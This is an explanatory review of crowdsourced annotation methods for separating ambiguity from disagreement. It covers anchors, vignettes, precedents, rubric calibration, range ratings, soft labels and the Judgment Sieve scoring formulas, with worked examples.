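The toxicity figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because workers who saw their own ratings had a larger first change on average (0.347 against 0.244), which makes a low ratio easier to reach. Their second change was still slightly larger than the other group's (0.095 against 0.077). The food task supports the idea better. The two groups had similar first changes (0.286 and 0.308), but the second change was only 0.027 for workers who saw their own ratings, against 0.171 for the others.

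Even a clear benefit would cover only a single session, whereas Abercrombie and colleagues tested workers over two weeks. A rater who can see an early mistake may also repeat it to stay consistent.

### How anchors fail

A seed needs a clear position. Comment A from the earlier example would be a poor anchor at 0.50. Every rater would accept it anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90, so nobody could say whether most new comments were more or less toxic than it. The cold start doesn't reveal this problem because people give each seed only one position. Chen and colleagues tried asking for ranges at that stage, but people had no anchors yet to compare the seeds with.

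The seeds also have to cover the whole scale. If the worst seed is a crude insult rated near the top of the scale, raters have little room above it for a threat that turns up later. They can squeeze the threat in, or they can start scoring insults lower, which makes later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues call this scale drift. Drawing more items during the cold start helps mainly with common types. If one comment in 1,000 is a threat, a random draw of 50 comments has about a 95% chance of containing none.

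For large datasets, Chen and colleagues propose working in rounds and drawing each round's anchors from the combined ratings of the previous one. They haven't tested this. Later raters could correct a badly placed seed, but small shifts could also build up, because each round takes its scale from the one before. They think deliberate shifts could be useful, for example in a benchmark whose scale moves as machine summaries improve, though a score of 0.7 would then mean different things in different years.

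A scale can also have too many examples on it. With 5,000 rated comments on a slider 1,000 pixels wide, moving the handle by one pixel passes five comments on average. Chen and colleagues suggest letting raters zoom in.

Long texts are harder to use as anchors because raters need time to read them. The studies used photos and comments of at most 280 characters, but someone rating summaries of news articles would also need to read the article behind each anchor. Some items are also hard to compare across contexts. For example, translations of two different sentences are harder to compare than two translations of the same sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest showing only anchors from the same context, but then each context would have its own scale unless something connected the scales.

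Finally, whoever places the seeds decides what the scale means. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because a requester can define a scale without long instructions. That suits a platform that wants raters to apply its policy, but not a researcher who wants to know what people think. In the earlier example, the three raters of comment B confidently gave it 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85. If the requester anchors similar comments at 0.85, the first two raters may follow the anchors instead of their own judgment, which would hide a real disagreement.

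### Letting respondents place the examples

Survey researchers can use examples without telling people how to rate them. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people to rate themselves and then several fictional people, described in short "anchoring vignettes", on the same scale. One question was how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". In one vignette, Alison lacks clean water but supports a candidate who promises to fix the problem and looks certain to win. In another, Moses also lacks clean water, but he cannot vote and suffers in silence.

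Everyone reads the same description of Moses, so people who rate his influence differently are probably using the scale differently. King and colleagues therefore replace each self-rating with its position relative to that person's own vignette ratings. With two vignettes, the code is 1 for a self-rating below both, 2 for a tie with the lower one, 3 for a rating between them, 4 for a tie with the higher one and 5 for a rating above both. J vignettes give 2J + 1 codes.

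The same calculation could correct item ratings. The two raters from earlier found a comment equally rude but scored it 0.5 and 0.3. If the first rater scores a mild jibe 0.2 and a standard insult 0.6, and the second scores them 0.1 and 0.4, both have placed the comment between the jibe and the insult, so both ratings get code 3.

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Mexican respondents reported less say in government than the Chinese respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from power. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in one of the examples. The researchers had no independent measure of political influence, so they relied on what else they knew about the two countries to support the corrected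 result.

The method assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for themselves and for the vignettes, and that everyone sees the same amount of influence in a given vignette, apart from random error.

The assumption about the vignettes is hard to meet for toxicity, because it requires comments that everyone finds equally toxic. People who disagree about comment B may also disagree about the vignettes, and the correction would then treat a difference of opinion as a difference in scale use. But if suitable comments exist, they could show whether the raters of comment B hold different views or read the scale differently, which ranges don't show.

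King and colleagues also object to relying on anchors that experts believe everyone interprets the same way, because the experts need a source for that knowledge. The same objection applies to Goldilocks when a requester places the seeds. With vignettes, researchers don't fix the positions in advance, but they still have to choose examples that people interpret the same way.

### Past cases as precedents

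Some judgments have no scale to anchor, such as deciding who is in the wrong in a quarrel. For these, Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, used past decisions as precedents, as courts do. The method was tested on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster behaved badly. Crowdworkers read a new post alongside similar past posts and their verdicts, then picked the past posts whose reasoning also applied to the new one. If the chosen posts shared a verdict, it became the worker's verdict, and if they conflicted, the result was "undetermined".

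Five workers judged each of 25 posts in each condition. The two verdicts counted as 1 and −1, and "undetermined" counted as 0. The standard error was 0.227 with precedents and 0.406 with written guidelines. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because workers with guidelines had to choose a verdict, so none of their answers counted as 0. If five workers split three to two, the standard error is 0.49. If the two dissenters count as undetermined instead, it is 0.24, even though the workers may be no closer to agreement.

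Chen then removed the ten past posts most similar to each new one. Workers still picked about as many precedents (1.21 on average, against 1.15 before), but they agreed less about which ones. The share who chose the most popular precedent fell from 52.8% to 43.0%. A requester could therefore detect a shortage of good precedents by checking whether raters choose the same ones. Chen warns that applying an unsuitable precedent can produce judgments that are consistent but wrong or biased. Precedents make errors easier to trace because the dataset records which past decisions each judgment relied on. If a community overturns one of those decisions, it can find the judgments to review.

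Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, measured accuracy by comparing new judgments with decisions each group had already made. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 from two demographic groups to moderate comments or rate toxicity. In four of the five groups, decisions made with precedents were significantly more accurate than those made with written guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. The gains were significant only when the chosen precedents determined the decision, not when participants saw the precedents and then decided for themselves.

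These results are better evidence than agreement alone, but they measure how well raters reproduce a group's past decisions. If a community has always removed harmless posts from newcomers, precedents will help raters keep removing them.

### Connecting separate scales with a rubric

Search results show how hard it is to compare items across contexts. A page about visas may be ideal for one query and useless for another. In September 2026, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, proposed connecting the queries with a fixed set of yes/no questions. Language models do the judging in this method, and the researchers compared the results with human grades. It has three steps:

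1. For each query, a model scores documents in groups of ten, and the researchers convert the results into Bradley–Terry scores.
2. The model answers five questions about every document. They range from whether its topic clearly relates to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. A statistical model uses these answers to put the scores from all queries on one scale.

The last step uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A test-taker's score depends on which questions they got right and how hard those questions were. Here the documents take the test. If θ is a document's relevance on the common scale, then

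P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates relevant documents from less relevant ones. A document with Bradley–Terry score s gets θ = τs + α. The researchers estimate the stretch τ and the shift α separately for each query, while β and γ stay the same for all queries. Because τ is always positive, the order of documents within a query does not change.

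In an invented example, the best document for each of two queries has a Bradley–Terry score of s = 1, so the two documents look equally good on those scores alone. Both queries have τ = 1. The example uses β = 0.71 and γ = 1.16, the values in one of the paper's datasets for the question of whether a document directly answers the query. If α is −0.29 for the first query, its document has θ = 0.71 and a 50% chance of a yes. If α is −3 for the second, its document has θ = −2 and about a 4% chance of a yes.

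Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade documents without seeing the models' scores. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 after.

Part of this agreement may come from a shared definition of relevance, because the researchers deliberately gave the human graders questions that resembled the rubric. The models and the graders also judged whether a document seemed relevant, so both could rate a page highly if it answered the query directly but incorrectly.

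Rubrics can fail in some of the same ways as seeds. Schmidt and colleagues compared how fifteen variants of their rubric ranked competing search systems. Clear differences between systems reversed only when the rubric ignored the query or had all its questions at one end of the scale, like a set of seeds that are all mild insults. The method also assumes that each question is equally demanding for every query, just as vignettes must mean the same thing to every respondent. That may not always be true, since treating a topic "in depth" could require far more of a page about tax law than of one about a film's release date.

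## Asking each rater for a range

Rated examples bring raters' scales closer together, but a single score doesn't show how sure each rater is. In the full version of Goldilocks, raters therefore give a range, and a wider range indicates more doubt.

### Finding the two bounds

The rater sets the bounds one at a time. The lower handle starts at the far left of the scale. The rater moves it right, past every anchor that is clearly less toxic than the new comment, and stops at the first one that isn't. The upper handle starts at the far right, and the rater moves it left past every anchor that is clearly more toxic. A rater with no doubt can bring the two handles together.

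Items the rater has finished stay on the scale as anchors, each with its own range. The software shows each anchor at its upper bound while the rater sets the lower handle, and at its lower bound while the rater sets the upper handle. A comment that is clearly worse than an anchor therefore gets a range entirely above the anchor's range.

Suppose the scale holds a mild jibe (0.15 to 0.25), an insult (0.45 to 0.55), a crude insult (0.65 to 0.75) and a threat (0.90 to 0.95). The rater is sure that a new comment is worse than the jibe, but not that it is worse than the insult, so they set the lower handle between 0.25 and 0.55, perhaps at 0.35. They are also sure that the comment is milder than the crude insult and the threat, but not that it is milder than the insult, so they set the upper handle between 0.45 and 0.65, perhaps at 0.60. The comment's range is then 0.35 to 0.60, which overlaps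 only the insult's.

Any two ranges from the same rater then imply a comparison. Item D is "more" than item E if D's lower bound is above E's upper bound, and "less" if D's upper bound is below E's lower bound. If the ranges overlap, the rater finds the items indistinguishable. Here are five invented raters:

| Rater | Range for D | Range for E | D compared with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.40 | More |
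| 2 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.50 | More |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Indistinguishable |
| 4 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.45 | Indistinguishable |
| 5 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.45 to 0.60 | Less |

Two of the five raters put D above E, one puts it below, and raters 3 and 4 can't tell. If each had given only the midpoint of their range, four of the five would seem to put D above E.

### Testing ranges against direct comparisons

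Chen and colleagues tested this in their Study 3, with the Wikipedia comments and food photos from Study 1 in groups of ten. Five workers gave ranges for each group. Other workers compared all 45 pairs in a group directly and could answer "more", "less" or "indistinguishable". The researchers then tried to predict how those answers would divide for each pair, using three kinds of data:

- **Ranges:** each worker's two ranges imply one of the three answers, as in the table above.
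- **Raw scores:** other workers gave single scores, and the item with the higher score counts as "more".
- **Confidence intervals:** the single scores for an item produce a 95% confidence interval around their average, and two items count as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap.

They measured the errors with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one, so lower is better.

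| Prediction from | Toxicity | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Raw scores | 0.367 | 0.449 |
| Confidence intervals | 0.451 | 0.597 |

Ranges did best in both tasks, but they beat raw scores by only 9% for toxicity and 6% for food. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. It is also hard to say how good 0.332 is, because even a perfect method would not reach zero. A second set of workers making the same comparisons would have given some different answers.

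The gain may come from the extra anchors rather than the ranges. Workers who gave ranges saw three anchors (text labels, rated examples and their own earlier ratings), whereas workers who gave single scores saw only text labels. In Study 1, rated examples alone reduced disagreement in both tasks. A group that gave single scores with all three anchors would have shown how much the ranges add.

Raw scores were also at a disadvantage because two positions on a fine slider almost never coincide. They therefore almost never predict "indistinguishable", even when a worker puts two comments at 0.50 and 0.51. Treating scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as tied might have closed some of the gap without asking workers for anything more.

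Confidence intervals were an even weaker alternative. They give one answer per pair, so they cannot represent a split among workers. They also describe uncertainty about the average score, which shrinks as more people rate the item, even though the item stays just as ambiguous. With the spread of 0.23 that Study 1 found for toxicity, the interval extends about 0.14 either side of the average for 10 raters, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000.

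Among pairs that raters could tell apart in direct comparisons, 43.5% for toxicity and 68.1% for food were wrongly classed as indistinguishable using confidence intervals, compared with 22.1% and 30.9% using ranges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the spread between raters exaggerates ambiguity, but with enough raters the confidence intervals would be narrow enough to understate it.

### What the width of a range means

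Ranges are worth collecting mainly if they add information beyond how much raters disagree. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the average width of an item's ranges and the width of its confidence interval. In both tasks R², the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, was below 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.1. They take this as evidence that ranges capture a different kind of uncertainty from disagreement between raters.

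A low correlation can also come from noise. Different people supplied the ranges and the single scores, and each measure rested on only a few people per item. The correlation a study can expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation between items that is not noise. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1. To hide a true correlation of 0.5, they would both have to be as low as 0.2. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

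The food task provides more persuasive evidence. Workers disagreed more about the less filling foods, but their ranges for those foods were no wider. Chen and colleagues suggest that people have different ideas about which foods aren't filling, and that each person is sure of their own. That would be rater disagreement without item ambiguity, as with comment B in the earlier example.

Width can also reflect the rater's habits. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024) reports a study in which 224 people rated how well various adjectives described them. On some items, people used a slider with two handles and showed by the width how much their behaviour varied between situations. The paper also estimates each person's general tendency to give wide or narrow ranges. This tendency correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 between adjectives about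 extraversion and adjectives about conscientiousness, although the positions of the ranges correlated at only about 0.3. Six to eight weeks later, people's widths still correlated with their earlier ones at 0.73 to 0.81.

Kloft and colleagues discuss the possibility that some people really are more variable in everything they do. The simpler explanation is that some people like wide ranges. Either way, a wide range may reflect the rater more than the item. In Study 3, the same five workers rated all ten items in a group, so five cautious workers would have made all ten items look ambiguous.

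A partial remedy is to compare the width of each range with that rater's average width. A width of 0.40 is normal for a rater whose ranges average 0.35 but unusually large for one whose ranges average 0.05. This only works if each rater sees a similar mix of clear and ambiguous items, because otherwise the correction would also remove real differences between items.

The anchors also affect how wide the ranges are. With seven evenly spaced anchors, neighbours are about 0.17 apart, and raters have nothing between them to compare an item with. Chen and colleagues note that the number of anchors largely determines how finely raters can place an item, and that an ambiguous anchor limits how narrow the ranges around it can be. The number of anchors grew during each session, from 7 for a worker's first item to 16 for the tenth, so ranges could have narrowed over a session even if the items were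 equally ambiguous.

### Doubts that raters don't notice

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, tested more directly whether people widen their ranges when they should. They had 40 people answer questions by drawing an ellipse along a scale, making it wider when their answer was less certain or less specific. Some questions had a built-in reason for a wide answer.

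In one task, people saw five rows of seven marbles and estimated how many in each row were blue, giving one range for all the rows. The researchers hid six marbles in every row, then three, then none. A wide range could mean that the rows differed or that the person couldn't see enough marbles. People widened their ranges in full proportion to the visible differences between rows, but only about four-fifths as much as they should have for hidden marbles.

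People also gave wider ranges when the question was unclear. They gave wider ranges when asked how well an invented word such as "brendacious" described them than when asked about "talkative". Their ranges for a count of blue marbles were about eleven times as wide when some marbles were only partly blue as when every marble was a solid colour.

But people can only report doubts they are aware of. In one question, a 10% recycling rate increased "by 50%", and people had to give the new rate. This could mean 15% or 60%, and the answers suggest that people split between the two readings without noticing there was a choice. The average range was three times as wide as for a question in which the rate "doubled", but the difference was not statistically significant.

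Raters who read "toxic" or "helpful" differently could all give narrow ranges. So range ratings can show that raters are unsure about an item, but they are a poor way to find out that the question is unclear.

A range can also be an exact answer, as "1 to 6" is when someone asks which numbers appear on a die. A rater might give a comment a toxicity range of 0.2 to 0.7 because some readers would find it mild and others cruel, or because the rater can't tell how toxic it is. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* (2023), which presents a statistical model for answers with two bounds, warns that a range's width can mix real variability, personal uncertainty and ambiguous wording, and that modelling alone cannot fix this. The instructions in Goldilocks avoid part of the problem by having raters stop at the anchors they can't confidently rank against the item.

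### Ranges that are too narrow

When a question has a factual answer, researchers can check whether people's ranges contain it. The ranges usually contain it less often than they should. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only about 30% to 35% of the time. Experts do better than laypeople, but their ranges also miss too often. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), participants gave 75% ranges for four questions, so well-calibrated ranges would have contained the true value for three of them on average. Experts averaged 1.82 and laypeople 0.49.

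People also pay little attention to the level of confidence that researchers ask for. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes an experiment in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Those asked to be 90% sure of their ranges made them no wider than those asked to be 50% sure.

One explanation, from *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a model of human judgment, is that people base a range on the few plausible values they think of, and a small sample rarely includes the extremes. If someone draws three values at random from everything they consider possible and reports the lowest and highest, the range will cover half of the possibilities on average. With n values, the average share is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so ten values would cover 82%.

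Toxicity has no true value to check a range against, but ranges that are too narrow would still make ambiguity look like disagreement. The three raters of comment A would each have accepted any score from 0.10 to 0.90. If each considered only scores near their own and they gave ranges of 0.10 to 0.20, 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.80 to 0.90, the data would be identical to those for comment B.

Asking for the two bounds separately, as Goldilocks does, may slightly reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite an earlier finding that it did so compared with asking for the whole range at once, perhaps because people search their knowledge twice. Goldilocks could even make the ranges too wide, because its handles start at the ends of the scale and people often stop a slider short of where they mean to put it. The ranges in Study 3 did fail to separate many pairs that people told apart in direct comparisons,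 but different people made those comparisons, so some mismatch was inevitable.

Experts can also give better ranges if they choose the range first and then state their confidence in it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested asking for a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess and a confidence level, in that order. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier studies.

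Another person may judge a range more accurately than the person who gave it. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, had 22 philosophy students and faculty members give ranges for 30 factual questions and say how confident they were in each range. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, 24 percentage points below participants' stated confidence. Participants then rated their confidence in another person's ranges, and the gap fell to 9 points.

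Swapping is less useful for opinions. When two raters estimate the same number in a factual task, one rater's low confidence in the other's range suggests the range may be wrong. In a toxicity task, a rater may doubt another's range because they hold a different view, so a measure meant to capture ambiguity would also capture disagreement.

### What ranges cost

Chen and colleagues recorded the median time workers took for a group of ten items, including training:

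| Task | Food (seconds) | Toxicity (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 single scores | 307.5 | 238 |
| 10 ranges | 429.5 | 592.5 |
| 45 comparisons | 513.5 | 502 |
| 10 scores and 45 comparisons | 821 | 740 |

Collecting ranges was 48% quicker for food and 20% quicker for toxicity than collecting both scores and comparisons, but few teams collect both. Ranges took 1.4 times as long as single scores for food and 2.5 times as long for toxicity. Someone also has to prepare the anchors for ranges. For toxicity, even comparing every pair was quicker than giving ranges, at least in a group of only ten.

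Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost of collecting ranges may not be worthwhile when disagreement mostly comes from noisy perception of something objective. They cite earlier simulations in which some learning algorithms gained more from cheap labels on new items than from better labels on fewer items. Ranges are more useful when a team needs to know why raters differ, because the team can use the ranges' widths and positions to score ambiguity and disagreement separately.

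### Stated confidence and multiple labels

Raters can also give a single score and then say how sure they are. This requires no anchors, but Ellerby and colleagues object that it doubles the number of answers and that people's confidence may change between the two questions. A confidence rating also doesn't show which other scores the rater would accept. A rater who is 60% sure of a toxicity score of 0.5 might think 0.4 is the most likely alternative, or might suspect that the comment is a veiled threat and should score 0.9.

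When a task asks for a category instead of a position on a scale, a rater can name several labels or divide probability among them. Suppose every rater is 51% sure that a photo shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car. If each must pick one label, they all pick "truck", and the photo looks unambiguous in the data. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, use a similar example to argue for asking each rater for probabilities.

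They collected such answers for 1,000 small photos in ten categories. Raters named the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label with its own probability, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. If a rater gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the labels the rater had not ruled out. The result is a soft label, a set of probabilities instead of a single category.

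Image classifiers trained on soft labels from about 6 raters per photo did about as well as classifiers trained on single labels from about 51. But each soft label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single label, so the 6 raters together spent about 192 seconds per photo and the 51 spent about 92. Soft labels therefore help most when raters are scarce, for example when labelling medical images requires specialists.

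Most of the benefit may come from naming a second label rather than from giving probabilities. Collins and colleagues built labels that gave equal weight to each rater's top two choices. They used cross-entropy to measure how far the classifiers' predictions were from people's answers, with lower scores being better. The equal-weight labels scored 1.300, the full soft labels 1.281 and the single labels from 51 raters 1.293. Collins and colleagues conclude that the probabilities help, but these differences are well within the margins of error. Assuming that each part of the original task took equally long, they estimate that picking two labels would take 6 raters about 77 seconds per photo, compared with 92 seconds for 51 single labels.

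*Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) also found that more detailed answers were not better. In the study, 1,960 workers placed 40 photos of ambiguous facial expressions on a five-point scale from negative to positive emotion. The goal was to estimate how 50 workers would split if each picked one label. Different groups picked one label, ticked all plausible labels, ranked the plausible labels or divided 100 tokens among them. Within each format, some workers gave their own view and others predicted what other workers would choose.

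Ticking every label that others might choose worked best. It matched the accuracy of ten single choices with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less total time. Dividing tokens among the labels took longer and gave worse estimates than ticking, because workers tended to put too many tokens on too few labels. People show similar overconfidence when they give numerical ranges.

The method that performed best in this study is less suitable for separating ambiguity from disagreement, because workers predicted the spread of other people's answers, which combines the two. A rater may be certain that a joke is offensive but also tick "not offensive" because they know many people will laugh. To measure ambiguity, the instructions should ask which labels the rater personally finds reasonable. These labels are the rater's response set, which is also useful for evaluating models.

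### Ranges from a model

Language models can give ranges too. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released 8,376 test items for measuring 28 tendencies in AI systems, such as risk aversion and cooperativeness (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). Each item has a range on a scale from −3 to +3. For cooperativeness, −3 means refusing almost all joint work and +3 means cooperating at almost any cost. A system should answer an item with the range −2 to +3 correctly unless its cooperativeness is below −2.

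The paper's "rater", which assigns these ranges, is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not a person. GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended range that was not shown to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%.

These ranges don't measure human doubt or disagreement. A range of −2 to +3 is itself the answer, like "1 to 6" for a die, so it need not indicate doubt. Each item also has only one range from one model, so there is no second range to compare it with. The agreement between GPT-5.1 and the intended ranges doesn't establish that either is right, because both models worked from the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues say that the items have no ground truth and that they checked only internal consistency.

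## Scoring items for ambiguity and disagreement, and choosing a remedy

With range ratings, a team can give each item separate scores for ambiguity and disagreement. Chen and Zhang use these scores in Judgment Sieve, a procedure that adds context to the most ambiguous items and has people discuss the most disputed ones. Their experiment gives good evidence that context reduces ambiguity, but weaker evidence that guidelines written after a discussion reduce disagreement.

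### The two scores

An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. If n raters judge an item on a scale from 0 to 1, and rater i gives a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

The disagreement score depends on how far the ranges overlap. Overlap(i, j) is the share of rater i's range that lies inside rater j's range. Wide ranges overlap more by accident, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap they would expect if rater j had placed the range at random. They take this to be the width of rater j's range, uⱼ − lⱼ. They add up the results for each rater's peers, average over all raters and reverse the sign:

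Disagreement = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Overlap(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)].

A score of zero means the ranges overlap as much as would be expected by chance. A positive score means they overlap less, and a negative score means they overlap more.

In the earlier example, all three ranges for comment A run from 0.10 to 0.90, so its ambiguity score is 0.80. Because the ranges are identical, every overlap is 1, which is 0.20 above the expected 0.80. Adding this excess across each rater's two peers gives 0.40, so the disagreement score is −0.40.

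Comment B's raters gave ranges only 0.10 wide, so its ambiguity score is 0.10. None of the ranges overlap, so every overlap is 0.10 below the expected value. With two peers per rater, this gives a disagreement score of 0.20. The two scores distinguish the comments even though the single ratings were identical.

### Problems with the disagreement score

The disagreement score behaves oddly when raters are very sure. If no ranges overlap, it depends only on their width, so it falls as the raters become more certain. Here are some variations on comment B:

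| Item | Three raters' ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | All 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Comment B | 0.10 to 0.20, 0.45 to 0.55, 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B with surer raters | 0.14 to 0.16, 0.49 to 0.51, 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B with less sure raters | 0.00 to 0.30, 0.35 to 0.65, 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B with closer ranges | 0.35 to 0.45, 0.46 to 0.56, 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

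If the raters become more certain without changing their minds, the disagreement score drops from 0.20 to 0.04, and if they become less certain, it rises to 0.60. The distance between their ranges doesn't affect the score, so three raters who all place the comment near the middle produce the same score as three who spread across the whole scale. In general, the disagreement score cannot exceed n − 1 times the ambiguity score. A team that looks for the highest disagreement scores may therefore miss the items on which people hold firm and opposite views.

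If a rater gives a range of zero width, the formula divides by zero. The team could count such a rating as a full overlap if it falls inside the other rater's range, and as no overlap if it doesn't. But if one rater is certain of 0.10 and the other of 0.90, their disagreement score would then be 0, which is supposed to mean that their ranges overlap as much as chance would predict.

The score's magnitude also grows with the number of raters, because the formula sums over each rater's peers instead of averaging. Three raters who all accept 0.10 to 0.90 produce a score of −0.40, while ten produce −1.80. Dividing by n − 1 would give −0.20 in both cases. The number of raters only distorts comparisons between items with different numbers of ratings.

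Overlap is also asymmetric. Suppose one rater accepts 0.45 to 0.55 and another accepts 0.10 to 0.90. The wide range covers all of the narrow one, but the narrow range covers an eighth of the wide one. After the subtraction for chance, the narrow rater's agreement with the wide one is 0.20, while the wide rater's agreement with the narrow one is 0.025. Chen and Zhang defend this by arguing that the wide rater accepts every score the narrow one does, but not the other way round. The item's score averages both directions, so the asymmetry matters mainly for comparing raters.

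Finally, the expected overlap is wrong near the ends of the scale. A range 0.80 wide has to fit between 0 and 1, so it cannot start above 0.20. Wherever it lies, it covers at least 87.5% of comment A's range, and the average over all positions is about 94%, not 80%. With that correction, comment A's disagreement score is about −0.13 instead of −0.40. Most of the apparent agreement arises because such wide ranges have little room to differ. Comment B's score barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.22.

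Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use a formula that avoids the problem with confident raters. They measure how ambiguous a policy is by asking raters whether it permits a particular case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater gets x = 1 for "permits" alone, x = 0 for "prohibits" alone and x = 0.5 for both or neither. If x̄ is the average of these values and s² is their variance across raters, then

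4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + 4s².

The total runs from 0 to 1. The first term on the right is the part due to uncertainty within raters, and the second is the part due to differences between them. If two of four raters are sure the policy permits the case and the other two are sure the policy prohibits it, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. If all four have x = 0.5, the first is 1 and the second is 0.

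However, a value of 0.5 doesn't always indicate doubt. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material at a school that bans AI for homework. A rater may be quite sure that the rule doesn't cover this and so answer "no" to both questions.

The same kind of split works for ranges if we treat every score within a range as equally acceptable. A range of width w then has a variance of w²/12, which measures ambiguity, and the variance of the midpoints measures disagreement. Comment A gets 0.053 for ambiguity and 0 for disagreement, while comment B gets 0.001 and 0.082. Raters who are confident but far apart now produce a high disagreement score, and zero-width ranges no longer cause problems.

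### Matching the remedy to the cause

Judgment Sieve works in rounds:

1. Raters give ranges, and the team computes both scores for every item.
2. If an item's ambiguity score exceeds a threshold, the team finds more context and attaches it to that item.
3. If an item's disagreement score exceeds a threshold, a new group rates the item, discusses it in a chat and writes a general guideline for similar cases.
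4. The team adds the guidelines to the instructions for all raters.
5. Raters judge the items again, and the team repeats the process until the scores are low enough.

What counts as context depends on the task. Content moderators could ask colleagues to collect logs and other evidence, while a team that labels photos could take clearer photos. Chen and Zhang also suggest asking workers to invent context that makes an item clear. This could produce useful training data, but a comment with an invented background is a new item, so its rating doesn't establish how toxic the original was.

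More context won't always make raters agree. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. The raters still disagreed on many items after receiving more context.

When an item scores high on both ambiguity and disagreement, Chen and Zhang deal with the ambiguity first, because earlier research found that discussions can fail when people lack information. They would consider starting with discussion if the topic is new. For example, moderators who faced COVID-19 misinformation may have had to discuss their standards before they knew which evidence to collect.

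Harvey and colleagues also match remedies to causes of disagreement. If an item doesn't contain enough information, they suggest processing the data differently or removing the item. If the answer depends on raters' values, they suggest clearer instructions or different categories. If raters haven't followed the instructions, the team can retrain them, give them feedback or exclude them. Removing ambiguous items is easy, but a toxicity filter will still receive ambiguous comments once it is in use.

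Judgment Sieve has no step for detecting errors. A careless rater who gives a narrow range in the wrong place looks just like a confident dissenter. Finding such a mistake through group discussion takes a lot of the raters' time. Chen and Zhang intend their method to supplement the usual checks for errors.

### Testing context and guidelines

Chen and Zhang tested the remedies by having raters score 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. One group of raters saw only the items and the ordinary instructions. A second group also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the preceding comment. A third group saw no context but received extra guidelines. Each group had 25 raters per task, and each rater judged ten items, so every item received five ratings in each condition.

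The guidelines came from 40 other workers, who discussed items in groups of two or three. They could see each other's ranges and couldn't leave a discussion until someone had proposed a guideline. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers added six guidelines to the word task and five to the toxicity task. Paying workers for the discussions cost at least $400 per task, whereas one set of 250 ratings cost about $125 for word pairs and $175 for comments.

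The researchers then looked at the five items in each task with the highest ambiguity scores and the five with the highest disagreement scores under the ordinary instructions. These are the main results:

| Remedy and items | Score | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, most ambiguous tenth | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines, most disputed tenth | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |
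| Context, all items | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% |

All four reductions in the most ambiguous and most disputed items were statistically significant, unlike the small increases across all items. The disagreement percentages are harder to interpret because that score can be negative and its zero point depends on the questionable estimate of chance overlap.

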